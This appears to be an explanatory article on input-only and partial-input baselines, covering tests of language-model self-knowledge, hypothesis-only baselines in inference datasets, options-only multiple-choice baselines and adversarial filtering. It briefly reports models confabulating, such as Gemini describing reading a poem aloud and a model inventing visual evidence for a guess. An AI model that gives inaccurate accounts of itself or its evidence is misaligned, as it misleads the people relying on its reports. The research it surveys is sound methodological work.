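# Input-only baselines as a control for claims of model self-knowledge

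## Claims of self-knowledge and what an input-only baseline tests

An input-only baseline is a control for studies that test whether a language model knows anything about itself. When a model correctly reports a fact about itself, a researcher trains a separate classifier to predict the same fact from only the text the model received, then compares the classifier's score with the model's.

Suppose a model takes a quiz with 1,000 questions, half on geography and half on the pop music of the 1970s. It answers 75% of the geography questions and 25% of the music questions correctly. Before each question, it forecasts whether it will answer correctly, and 75% of its forecasts come true. A classifier that sees only each question's topic can also score 75% by forecasting "right" for geography and "wrong" for music, so the model's score alone doesn't show that it has a fair idea of what it knows.

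The tie shows that a score of 75% is possible without looking inside the model, so the score isn't evidence that the model drew on anything inside itself. The tie doesn't show that the model lacks self-knowledge, or even that it went by topic. Its forecasts may have been right three times in four within each topic. In that case, it predicted about 94 of its 125 misses on geography questions, while the topic rule predicts none, and its overall score would still be 75%. Telling these cases apart requires checking the individual forecasts or testing the model on questions where the topic is no help.

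### Terms

The prompt is the text a model receives. The model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a fixed vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the layer-0 embedding, and it does not depend on the surrounding text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recalculates them using the context. A token's vector at a given layer is a hidden state, and researchers also call its numbers the model's activations.

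A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a model's hidden states to predict a label, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) describe a hidden state as having two parts. The public part carries features of the question that any model could extract by reading it, such as its topic. The private part carries information specific to one model, such as whether it retrieved the answer from memory. An input-only baseline can capture only the public part.

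A self-report is a model's output about its own knowledge, future behaviour or internal state. Self-knowledge is the ability people infer from accurate self-reports. A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer of its input cannot readily recover.

"Introspection" here means only the narrower claim that a report draws on internal states, and researchers disagree about it. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links the internal state to the report. They reject a case in which Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described reading it aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They accept one in which Gemini correctly judged from the style of its own responses that its sampling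 temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) was low. Anyone else with the same responses could have made the same guess. A report can therefore pass their test without privileged access, so an input-only baseline tests only the stronger claim that the model has such access, not introspection in their sense.

These studies often measure success by accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common each outcome is. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, always predicting "right" scores 90%. The score from always guessing the more common outcome is called the majority-class baseline, and it is the minimum score to beat. In the invented quiz it is 50%, since the model gets 500 of the 1,000 questions right. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive case a higher score than a random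 negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1, regardless of how common each outcome is. The topic classifier in the quiz has an AUROC of 0.75, which happens to equal its accuracy.

### Four things a model can report about itself

What the classifier has to do without depends on what the model is reporting.

*Whether it knows an answer.* In the quiz, the classifier gets the question and a record of which earlier questions the model got right, but not the model's attempt at retrieval, its confidence or its answer. The classifier does learn something about the model, because its training labels come from the model's results, but it lacks any information the model could add about this particular question.

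Some claims of self-knowledge are about what a model would do, such as a report that it would have answered differently if some detail of the prompt had changed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models on yes-or-no claims about their own behaviour and distinguishes two ways of getting them right. A model can rely on what the training examples teach about how it behaves, or it can draw on privileged access as well. An input-only classifier can use only the first way, because it gets the description of the situation but can't run the model on it or use anything such a run would produce. The model itself may be able to simulate such a run by working through the case as though it were facing it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that such a self-simulation would count as privileged access, but deny that it would be introspection in the strong sense.

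Some experiments test whether a model can tell what state its activations are in. The experimenter picks a direction in the space of hidden states and sorts sentences into two bins by how far their hidden states point along it. The experimenter then shows the model some sentences with their bins and asks for the bin of a new sentence. Although hidden states define the bins, the words alone may reveal the right one, because the model computes its hidden states from the text. In the experiments that Singh and colleagues re-examined, classifiers that saw only the input, not the hidden states, matched the models.

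*Whether someone has altered them.* In concept injection, an experimenter adds a vector representing a concept to the model's hidden states and asks whether the model notices anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised the test in 2025 and found that models could at least sometimes detect and describe the injected concept, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). The injection leaves no trace in the prompt, so a classifier that reads only the prompt can do no better than guess, and running one would add no information. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical of Lindsey's conclusion, grant that his design satisfies the privileged-access condition.

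### Withholding what the claim calls necessary

If a model's reports are accurate because the model has access to X, then a predictor without X should be less accurate. Researchers can test this by removing X and checking whether accuracy falls. Those who build language benchmarks use the same test when they train a hypothesis-only baseline, which is given only one of the two sentences the task is supposed to require.

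If accuracy doesn't fall, X was not needed for that score on those items, though it could still help on a subset of them. Ashuach and colleagues found such a case with a different baseline, probes on another model's hidden states. On full test sets, these probes predicted a model's correctness about as well as probes on its own hidden states did, which seemed to show that the model had no private information. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a signal about one model's success was also a signal about the other's. When the researchers scored only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes on a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and still none in mathematics.

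If accuracy does fall, the model may have had access to something private, or the classifier may have made poor use of the input. Suppose the model in the quiz had scored 82% against the topic classifier's 75%. The extra seven points could come from self-knowledge, but they could as easily come from the wording of the questions, which is public but which the topic label leaves out. A gap is evidence of privileged access only to the extent that no better classifier could close it using the same text.

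Even if no input-only baseline could close the gap, that would not prove introspection in the strong sense. Singh and colleagues treat privileged access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection, and they use sentiment analysis as a comparison. A model that labels a film review as favourable reads the label off its hidden states, since it has nothing else to read from, but nobody supposes that it is examining its own representation of sentiment. They also ask for evidence that the model represents its own states as such, which an input-only baseline is not designed to provide.

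### The same control with people

Psychologists were asking how well outsiders could explain a person's behaviour long before language models existed. The best-known example is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed evidence that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In several of the experiments, observers read a description of the set-up and guessed what had influenced the participants. Their guesses resembled the participants' own accounts, including the mistakes. For instance, the presence of bystanders affected whether people helped someone in distress, but people who had failed to help denied that bystanders had influenced them, and observers likewise denied that bystanders would make any difference.

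In one of these experiments, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The women rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had swayed each rating. Observers who never saw the file said how such details would affect such ratings in general. The two groups' answers correlated between .77 and .99, depending on the quality. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, where participants' reports correlated .94 with the true effects and observers' guesses correlated .98. Participants' reports were inaccurate for liking, sympathy and flexibility (correlations of -.31, .14 and .11), and the observers did no better.

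These ties are of two kinds. On the other three ratings, there was no accurate report to explain. On the intelligence rating, participants were right, but as with the quiz, their accuracy did not show self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than observers' reports based on a general description. An input-only baseline applies roughly the same rule to models.

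The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Each correlation compares group averages across just five details, and the averaging mostly removed whatever individual women knew about their own reasons. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence of access in it. Nisbett and Wilson also meant their conclusion to apply only to people's reports of their reasons. In a passage quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, they allow that people know more than observers do about their own sensations, emotions and plans.

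A better experiment can show people outperforming observers at reporting what drove their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then say how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. Observers saw all of those choices, which gave them far more information than a summary description, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers' reports still correlated more strongly with the estimated weights than the observers' reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

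Research on how people judge their own memory is an even closer parallel to the quiz. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, compared two accounts of these judgments. The direct-access account says that people read off the strength of a memory trace. Koriat favoured the view that they infer what they will remember from how hard the material looks, how they studied it, and how easily the answer comes to mind. In his first experiment, students studied pairs of Hebrew words and estimated their chances of recalling the second word from the first. Among those who studied the same list twice, the second round raised recall by 30 percentage points but predictions by only 16. Easy pairs beat hard ones by 29 points in recall and 35 in predictions. If the students had been reading trace strength, repetition and difficulty should each have changed predictions as much as recall.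 Instead, the students relied on how hard the pairs looked, which anyone else looking at the screen could also see.

Someone who judges from cues may still have privileged access, because some cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, are hidden from observers. Koriat thought that people shift towards such internal cues with practice, and the students who saw the same list twice did come to rely less on how hard the pairs looked. The equivalent for a language model would be some internal trace of how readily it retrieved an answer. An input-only baseline tests only for inference from cues in the text, so it can't rule out inference from a trace of this kind.

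*A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) is probably the most useful precedent, because an outside predictor was more accurate than people's own predictions, yet people still knew something that it didn't capture. After 168 students had each failed to answer some general-knowledge questions, they ranked those questions by "feeling of knowing" (how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer) and were then tested on them. The researchers compared each student's ranking with two others drawn from earlier groups of people, one based on how many had recalled the answer and the other on how strong a feeling of knowing was reported by those who hadn't.

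| Predictor of a student's later performance | Mean correlation | Chance of ordering two items correctly |
|---|---|---|
| How many other people recalled the answer | .38 | .69 |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | .28 | .64 |
| Other people's average feeling of knowing | .12 | .56 |

The last column uses Nelson and colleagues' conversion, half the correlation plus one half, and can be read much like an AUROC. The difficulty of a question for other people predicted whether a student would recognise the answer better than the student's own feeling did. That advantage came mainly from the students who took multiple-choice tests, and it vanished for those who had to relearn the answers. When the researchers compared pairs of questions that were about equally hard for other people, the student's own feeling still predicted performance (.34), but difficulty no longer did (.08). So the students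 had private information, even though their overall judgments were less accurate than predictions from average difficulty.

Item difficulty comes from other people's attempts at the same question rather than from the question's wording, so it is not quite an input-only baseline. An outsider's accuracy also depends on how much the outsider sees. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), 106 people predicted which answers they would recognise for questions they had left unanswered. An observer who had watched each person's attempts at recall also predicted which answers that person would recognise, as did a judge who knew almost nothing about the person. The people themselves predicted most accurately, followed by the observers and then the judges.

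## Hypothesis-only and question-only baselines in language benchmarks

Hypothesis-only baselines come from research on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how the second relates to the first. Given the premise, the label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. One premise in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock is an entailment. The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, and the hypothesis that she isn't taking money for them is a contradiction.

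Labeling a hypothesis should require its premise. A hypothesis-only baseline tests this by training a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels alone. It is the best-known partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees only part of the input a task should need. An input-only baseline for self-knowledge is similar, but its classifier sees the whole text and no information from the model being tested.

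### How crowd workers gave the labels away

SNLI contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers took the premises from Flickr photo captions, showed each one to a crowd worker (someone paid to do small online tasks), and asked for three new sentences, one per label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) argued that workers fell into habits that let them write quickly, and that these habits left patterns, called annotation artifacts, that reveal the label.

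"Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" trained fastText to predict labels from hypotheses alone, without the premises. fastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and neighbouring word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always guessing the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset whose sources include fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9% on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, against about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

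The words that give away the label suggest how the workers wrote their sentences. For entailment, they made the premise vaguer by changing a dog to an "animal", a guitar to an "instrument", and an exact number to "some" or "at least". For neutral, they added a plausible detail, such as an adjective like "tall" or "sad", or a reason beginning with "because". For contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was asleep and so couldn't be doing what the caption describes. The word "cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Sentence length was another clue, because neutral sentences tended to be long and entailments short. The instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. For a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers included "animals outdoors" for entailment and "to catch a stick"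 for neutral.

Some of these cues predict the label almost perfectly. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" in SNLI's training data are contradictions. But each such word is fairly rare, so a classifier gets to 67% accuracy by combining many of them. The fault is in how the words are distributed across the labels, so a person checking the items one at a time would find nothing to correct. For example, "Nobody is outside" really does contradict a caption about a man in a park.

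Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much the artifacts had helped published models. They labeled a test item "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it didn't, then retrained three well-known models that read both the premise and the hypothesis. The best, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the full SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI items from genres seen in training, it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%, respectively. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that most of their success comes from easy items.

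That conclusion is a little too strong. Easy items make up two thirds of the SNLI test set, so a model equally good at easy and hard items would get about 67% of its correct answers from the easy ones. DIIN got about 72% of its correct answers from them, which is not much more. Hard items are defined as those fastText gets wrong, so a model that relied on the same cues would do terribly on them. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must have been using the premise. The baseline does change how its overall score of 86.5% should be interpreted. That score is 52 points above guessing, but only about 20 of those points clearly required the premise.

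Later models narrowed the gap but did not close it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa, a stronger model from 2019, scored 91.7% on the full test and 82.7% on the same hard items. They also built a harsher split, based on phrases that strongly predict a label. RoBERTa scored 98.9% where every such phrase in the hypothesis pointed to the right label and 75.8% where every one pointed to a wrong label. The second group may also be harder in other ways, but the phrases very likely account for some of the difference.

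### Ten datasets compared

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test on ten datasets with a neural network instead of fastText. They grouped the datasets by how they were made. For "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. For "judged" datasets, people only labelled sentence pairs that came from elsewhere. "Recast" datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

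| Type | Dataset | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI (familiar genres) | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| Judged | SciTail | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Judged | JOCI | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| Judged | ADD-1 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Judged | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Judged | MPE | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Recast | SPR | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| Recast | FN+ | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| Recast | DPR | 50.0 | 50.0 |

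The hypothesis-only baseline did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with the largest margins where people had written the hypotheses. On SPR, it also beat the best published result of 80.6%, which came from a system that could read both the premise and the hypothesis.

Not all of these gains come from writing habits. Some SPR hypotheses say that experts or a campaign were sentient, and a classifier can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different category of bias because it is true of the world and not just of the dataset. In FN+, a program had swapped words in and out of sentences, and the hypotheses that didn't follow from their premises were often ungrammatical, which the classifier seems to have picked up on. A baseline's score doesn't distinguish between these sources, so someone has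 to look at the items.

The four ties are weak evidence that the hypotheses contain no cues. On those datasets the classifier gave every item the most common label, but they are also the four smallest datasets, with roughly 10,000 pairs or fewer, so it may have had too little data to learn from. One of them, SICK, certainly contains cues. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on SNLI and MultiNLI, which reached AUROCs of 0.625 and 0.608 on SICK. On JOCI the same two classifiers scored 0.508 and 0.459, so cues learned from one dataset can be useless or slightly misleading on another.

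### Removing the question, the passage or the picture

Reading comprehension tasks consist of a passage and a question about it. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed each in turn. To keep the models' designs unchanged, they altered the data, either pairing passages with random questions or filling the passage with random words and scattering the candidate answers among them.

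| Benchmark | Full input (%) | Question only (%) | Passage only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN news articles | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1, a measure of word overlap) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The problem was worse on bAbI, a set of 20 artificial reasoning tasks. A model given only the passage scored over 50% on 14 of them. On one task, a model given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for a model given both.

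An older type of network predicted missing verbs in the Children's Book Test more accurately without the passage (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). The network was probably bad at using the passage, since a competent reader could ignore an unhelpful passage and do no worse. Partial-input results always depend on the classifier as well as the dataset.

Kaushik and Lipton praised CNN and SQuAD as better built. CNN replaces names with anonymous markers, so a model can't rely on what it remembers about a famous person. The 4% question-only score on SQuAD is weaker evidence of good design than it seems, because SQuAD's answers are stretches of the passage. A model without the passage has almost nothing to choose from, even if the questions contain many give-away patterns.

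*VQA* (2015), which introduced a large dataset of questions about pictures, already included this control. Its best model scored 57.8%, and a version given only the question scored 50.4%. People scored 83.3% with the picture and 40.8% without it. The question-only model outscored people who answered without the picture, presumably because it had learned which answers were common from thousands of examples in the dataset.

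Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, attribute those patterns to people writing the questions while looking at the pictures. People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower unless the picture shows one, and answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. For each question, they found a second, similar picture with a different answer, so that a model that sees only the question must get one of the two wrong. Without retraining, the question-only model fell from 48.2% to 41.4% on the balanced test, and the strongest model fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

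The second drop confirms, as Goyal and colleagues concluded, that the models had absorbed the biases of the questions. But the strongest model's lead over the blind one hardly changed (12.2 points before balancing, 12.8 after), so its gain from the pictures was real and remained after balancing. Retraining on a balanced set of the original size widened the lead to 14.6 points. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) made the test harder by re-dividing the data so that the most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test.

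### An argument test that BERT seemed to pass

The sharpest reversal came from a test of argument comprehension. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system picks which of two unstated assumptions, or warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google isn't a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) reports that the language model BERT scored 77% on its best run, three points below the score of people with no training in the task.

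Niven and Kao doubted the result, since the task seems to need world knowledge that nobody had supplied. They retrained BERT on the warrants alone, without claims or reasons, and it still reached 71% accuracy. Much of the signal came from the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and picking that warrant was right in 61% of those.

They attributed the last six points to two gains, four from giving BERT the reason and two from giving it the claim. This arithmetic is shaky because it compares the best of 20 runs in each condition, and on average BERT did worse with the extra text than with the warrants alone. A second test settles the matter. For each item, they negated the claim, which makes the other warrant the right one. Across the two versions, every warrant is correct once and wrong once, so no word in it can predict the answer. BERT, still trained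 on the original items, fell to 50% on average and 53% at best.

They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. That conclusion is fair for BERT trained on these 1,210 examples, but it doesn't show what BERT could have learned from examples without the cue.

### What benchmark papers began to report

After these results, beating a baseline that always guesses the most common label no longer counted as evidence of inference. Poliak and colleagues asked that every new inference model be compared with a version of itself given only the hypothesis, and Gururangan and colleagues released their hard subsets for testing. Kaushik and Lipton wanted papers on new reading models to also report scores with the question removed and with the passage removed. Without those scores, a model credited with matching questions to passages better may just be better at guessing from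 passages. They also worried that researchers had a motive to omit these baselines, because a dataset paper may be easier to publish without an unflattering one.

Recent benchmarks that combine images and text often include this control. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, runs its models once without the image and once without the question. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) adds a condition with neither, in which the model gets only the answer options. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) re-ran all 522 of its tasks three times on its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, without the pictures or other media. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 all three times, so most of its successes without the media were lucky guesses. Occasionally the wording of the question helped. When asked what process created a muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, the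 model guessed a flash flood and then made up visual evidence for it.

A high blind score can come from exam technique or general knowledge as well as from dataset artifacts. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, found that commercial models averaged 51.5% without the visual evidence, where chance is 25.9%, and attributed this to ordinary exam technique rather than leaked answers. To separate the possible causes, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trains a text-only model on part of a benchmark's test set and tests it on the rest, which shows how much the benchmark's own patterns reveal. On the benchmark MMMU, this model learned little, yet GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. GPT-4o was therefore relying on general knowledge. Either source would be a problem for a claim of self-knowledge, because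 outsiders can also use dataset patterns or general knowledge to judge which questions are hard.

### What a low score and a high score leave open

By 2019, researchers were also using partial-input baselines to certify datasets, taking a baseline's poor performance to mean that the dataset was sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two datasets to show why this doesn't follow. In the first, they copied each SNLI item three times, once with each label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. A hypothesis-only classifier can't beat chance, since each hypothesis appears equally often with every label, but a model that sees both sentences can read the answer from the premise. A premise-only baseline would detect this, so in the second dataset they split the answer into two code words, one in each sentence, so that neither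 sentence alone reveals the label. For example, code word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, neutral if it contains D and contradiction if it contains F.

These are extreme cases, but Feng and colleagues found a milder one in the real SNLI. They gave a hypothesis-only classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the items it had previously missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the extra word was "camera". A person wouldn't think that a camera rules out crying, but children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

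An input-only baseline for self-knowledge receives the whole prompt, so no cues in the text are withheld from it. But it can still miss some of them if the classifier is weak.

A baseline's success without the premise does not show that a full model ignores the premise. To test whether models do, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The label is contradiction under the original premise, where she is in a green field, and entailment under the new one, where she is in the Sahara. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer to both.

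RoBERTa, trained on the ordinary data with all its artifacts, mostly changed its answer. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible label changes, with 50 items for each, but only 42% on changes from neutral to entailment. On 300 further items from a related task, it scored about 75%. The word-counting model got 16% of the SNLI items right, so the edits hadn't introduced an easy new cue. The "but they don't" in the title is too blunt given the 42% score. The paper concludes more carefully that the model overcame the artifacts in many cases but not all.

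BERT on arguments and RoBERTa on inference both learned from data in which a partial-input baseline did well. On new items where the cue no longer predicted the right answer, BERT's performance collapsed, while RoBERTa's largely held up. No one could have known either result from the baseline alone.

### Answering from the options alone

Large language models can do better than chance on multiple-choice benchmarks when they see only the answer options, even with no special training. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the options without the questions, plus a few solved examples in the same format. They tested the models on ARC (school science), MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a text). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than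 always picking the most common answer letter. The largest gain was 33 points, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag.

Balepur and colleagues then tested three possible explanations for the models' success without the question. To test for memorised answers, they kept the question but replaced all four options with the correct one, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed. The models did little better than guessing. Next they had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU this was less accurate than seeing all the options together, so the models were apparently comparing them. Finally, they had the models guess the missing question and answer that, which worked about as well as answering from the options directly. In 43 cases on ARC, LLaMA-2 invented an answerable question and picked the right option, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original.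 Reconstructing the question is a kind of reasoning, though not the kind the benchmark is meant to test, and the researchers therefore warn against treating every options-only success as a superficial shortcut.

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and its multiple-choice version pairs one true answer with several false ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree with two rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. The first rule is to discard any answer that implies another one. If one option is that Jesus turned water into wine and another is that water can be turned into wine, the first can't be the only correct answer, because it implies the second. The second rule is to pick the odd one out, because the false answers tend to resemble each other. When Turner had a language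 model apply these rules, it answered about two thirds of the questions correctly.

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that models were never meant to see all the options together. The original scoring compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer, and the paraphrases were there to help grade free-form answers. The paper introduces a new version with one true and one false option, which rules out the odd-one-out trick. It also reports that models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which suggests that the models hadn't been relying on the tricks much.

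The new version has its own cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, and tested it on items not used in training.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
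| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMMU-Pro (no image either) | 10 | 51 |

Options-only baselines may beat chance partly because language models now write many of the wrong options. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra ones. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose slightly.

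Training also greatly affects how well a model can answer from the options alone. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it was only prompted with the options, and 41% after training. On GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, models that were only prompted with the options scored lower than on the original, but the trained classifier scored higher. Feng and colleagues had warned that a weak baseline could make a dataset look clean in this way.

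Some of the cues that give away the right answer are very simple. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) gave a logistic regression six surface features of each answer in the two-option TruthfulQA, including its length, how much it hedges and whether it opens with a negation. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, mostly because 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. On HaluEval QA, a test for made-up answers, the same six features reached an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the made-up answers were longer.

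As with SNLI, a model that can answer from the options alone doesn't necessarily do so when it also has the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Their solution is to remove the options, have the model answer in its own words, and use a second model to check whether the answer matches a reference. On a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify, they measured how well each format's grades agreed with the program's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Answer matching with a small model scored 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for problems that the tested model couldn't solve when it had to produce the answer itself.

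## Adversarial filtering: removing the items a baseline can solve

When a baseline solves a dataset it shouldn't be able to solve, researchers can report its score or change the dataset. Adversarial filtering changes the dataset by replacing or dropping items until the chosen baseline fails. Researchers have filtered several well-known benchmarks this way since 2018, and their experience is a good guide to what filtering would do to a test of self-knowledge.

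### Replacing wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method along with a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a moment in a video and asks which of four endings comes next. If a woman has just sat down at a piano on stage, for instance, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right ending usually comes from the video's next caption. People who write wrong answers leave artifacts, so the researchers had a language model write 1,023 endings per question and chose among them as follows:

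1. Assign nine generated endings to each question, then split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, find generated endings that the classifiers score below the real one. Swap two per question for unused endings that score higher.
4. Make a new random split and repeat until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

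The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as sentence length and word choice. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance during filtering. After crowd workers had checked the endings, the best model scored 59.2% on the finished questions and people scored 88%, where chance is 25%.

BERT reached 86% on SWAG later in 2018. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT scored 74.8% from the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words within each ending were also shuffled. Even the shuffled score was higher than the best earlier model's score on intact questions. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the language model that generated the endings wrote text too unlike human writing. With endings from GPT, a better text generator, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

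The HellaSwag dataset used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT as the classifier to filter them. BERT scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%. Producing that gap took human checking as well as filtering. On the questions from video captions, filtering alone cut BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%, presumably because many of the remaining "wrong" endings were reasonable. Crowd workers removed these over several rounds, which raised both BERT's score and people's.

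### Dropping predictable items

Many datasets have no generated answers to swap. For these, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, devised AFLite, which drops whole items. Their dataset asks which of two things a blank in a sentence refers to. If a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, "it" is the trophy; if it is too small, "it" is the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in such pairs, called twins. AFLite then worked like this:

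1. Train a language model (RoBERTa) on 6,000 items, discard those items, and use the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector.
2. Train 64 logistic regressions on these vectors, each on a different random 10,000 items, and have each one predict the answers to the items it did not train on.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of those predictions that were right. In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers have a say on any given item.
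4. Drop the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as the scores are at least 0.75.
5. Repeat with the remaining items until fewer than 500 qualify.

This left 12,282 items. A model could solve many of the dropped items by matching positive words with positive words and negative words with negative words. For example, if William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, the "weak" one is William and the "strong" one is Jason. No single word predicts the answer, so a search for such words would have missed this pattern.

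RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test after training on all the data, including the dropped items, while people scored 94.0%. It did no better than chance when trained on only the 9,248 filtered training items, but scored 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 items drawn at random from the unfiltered training data. Training on the dropped items evidently helped RoBERTa on the filtered test, so AFLite had probably removed useful examples along with those that gave away their answers.

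*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, an inference dataset in which a model can predict many of the labels from the hypothesis alone.

| | Full SNLI (%) | Filtered SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 77.8 |

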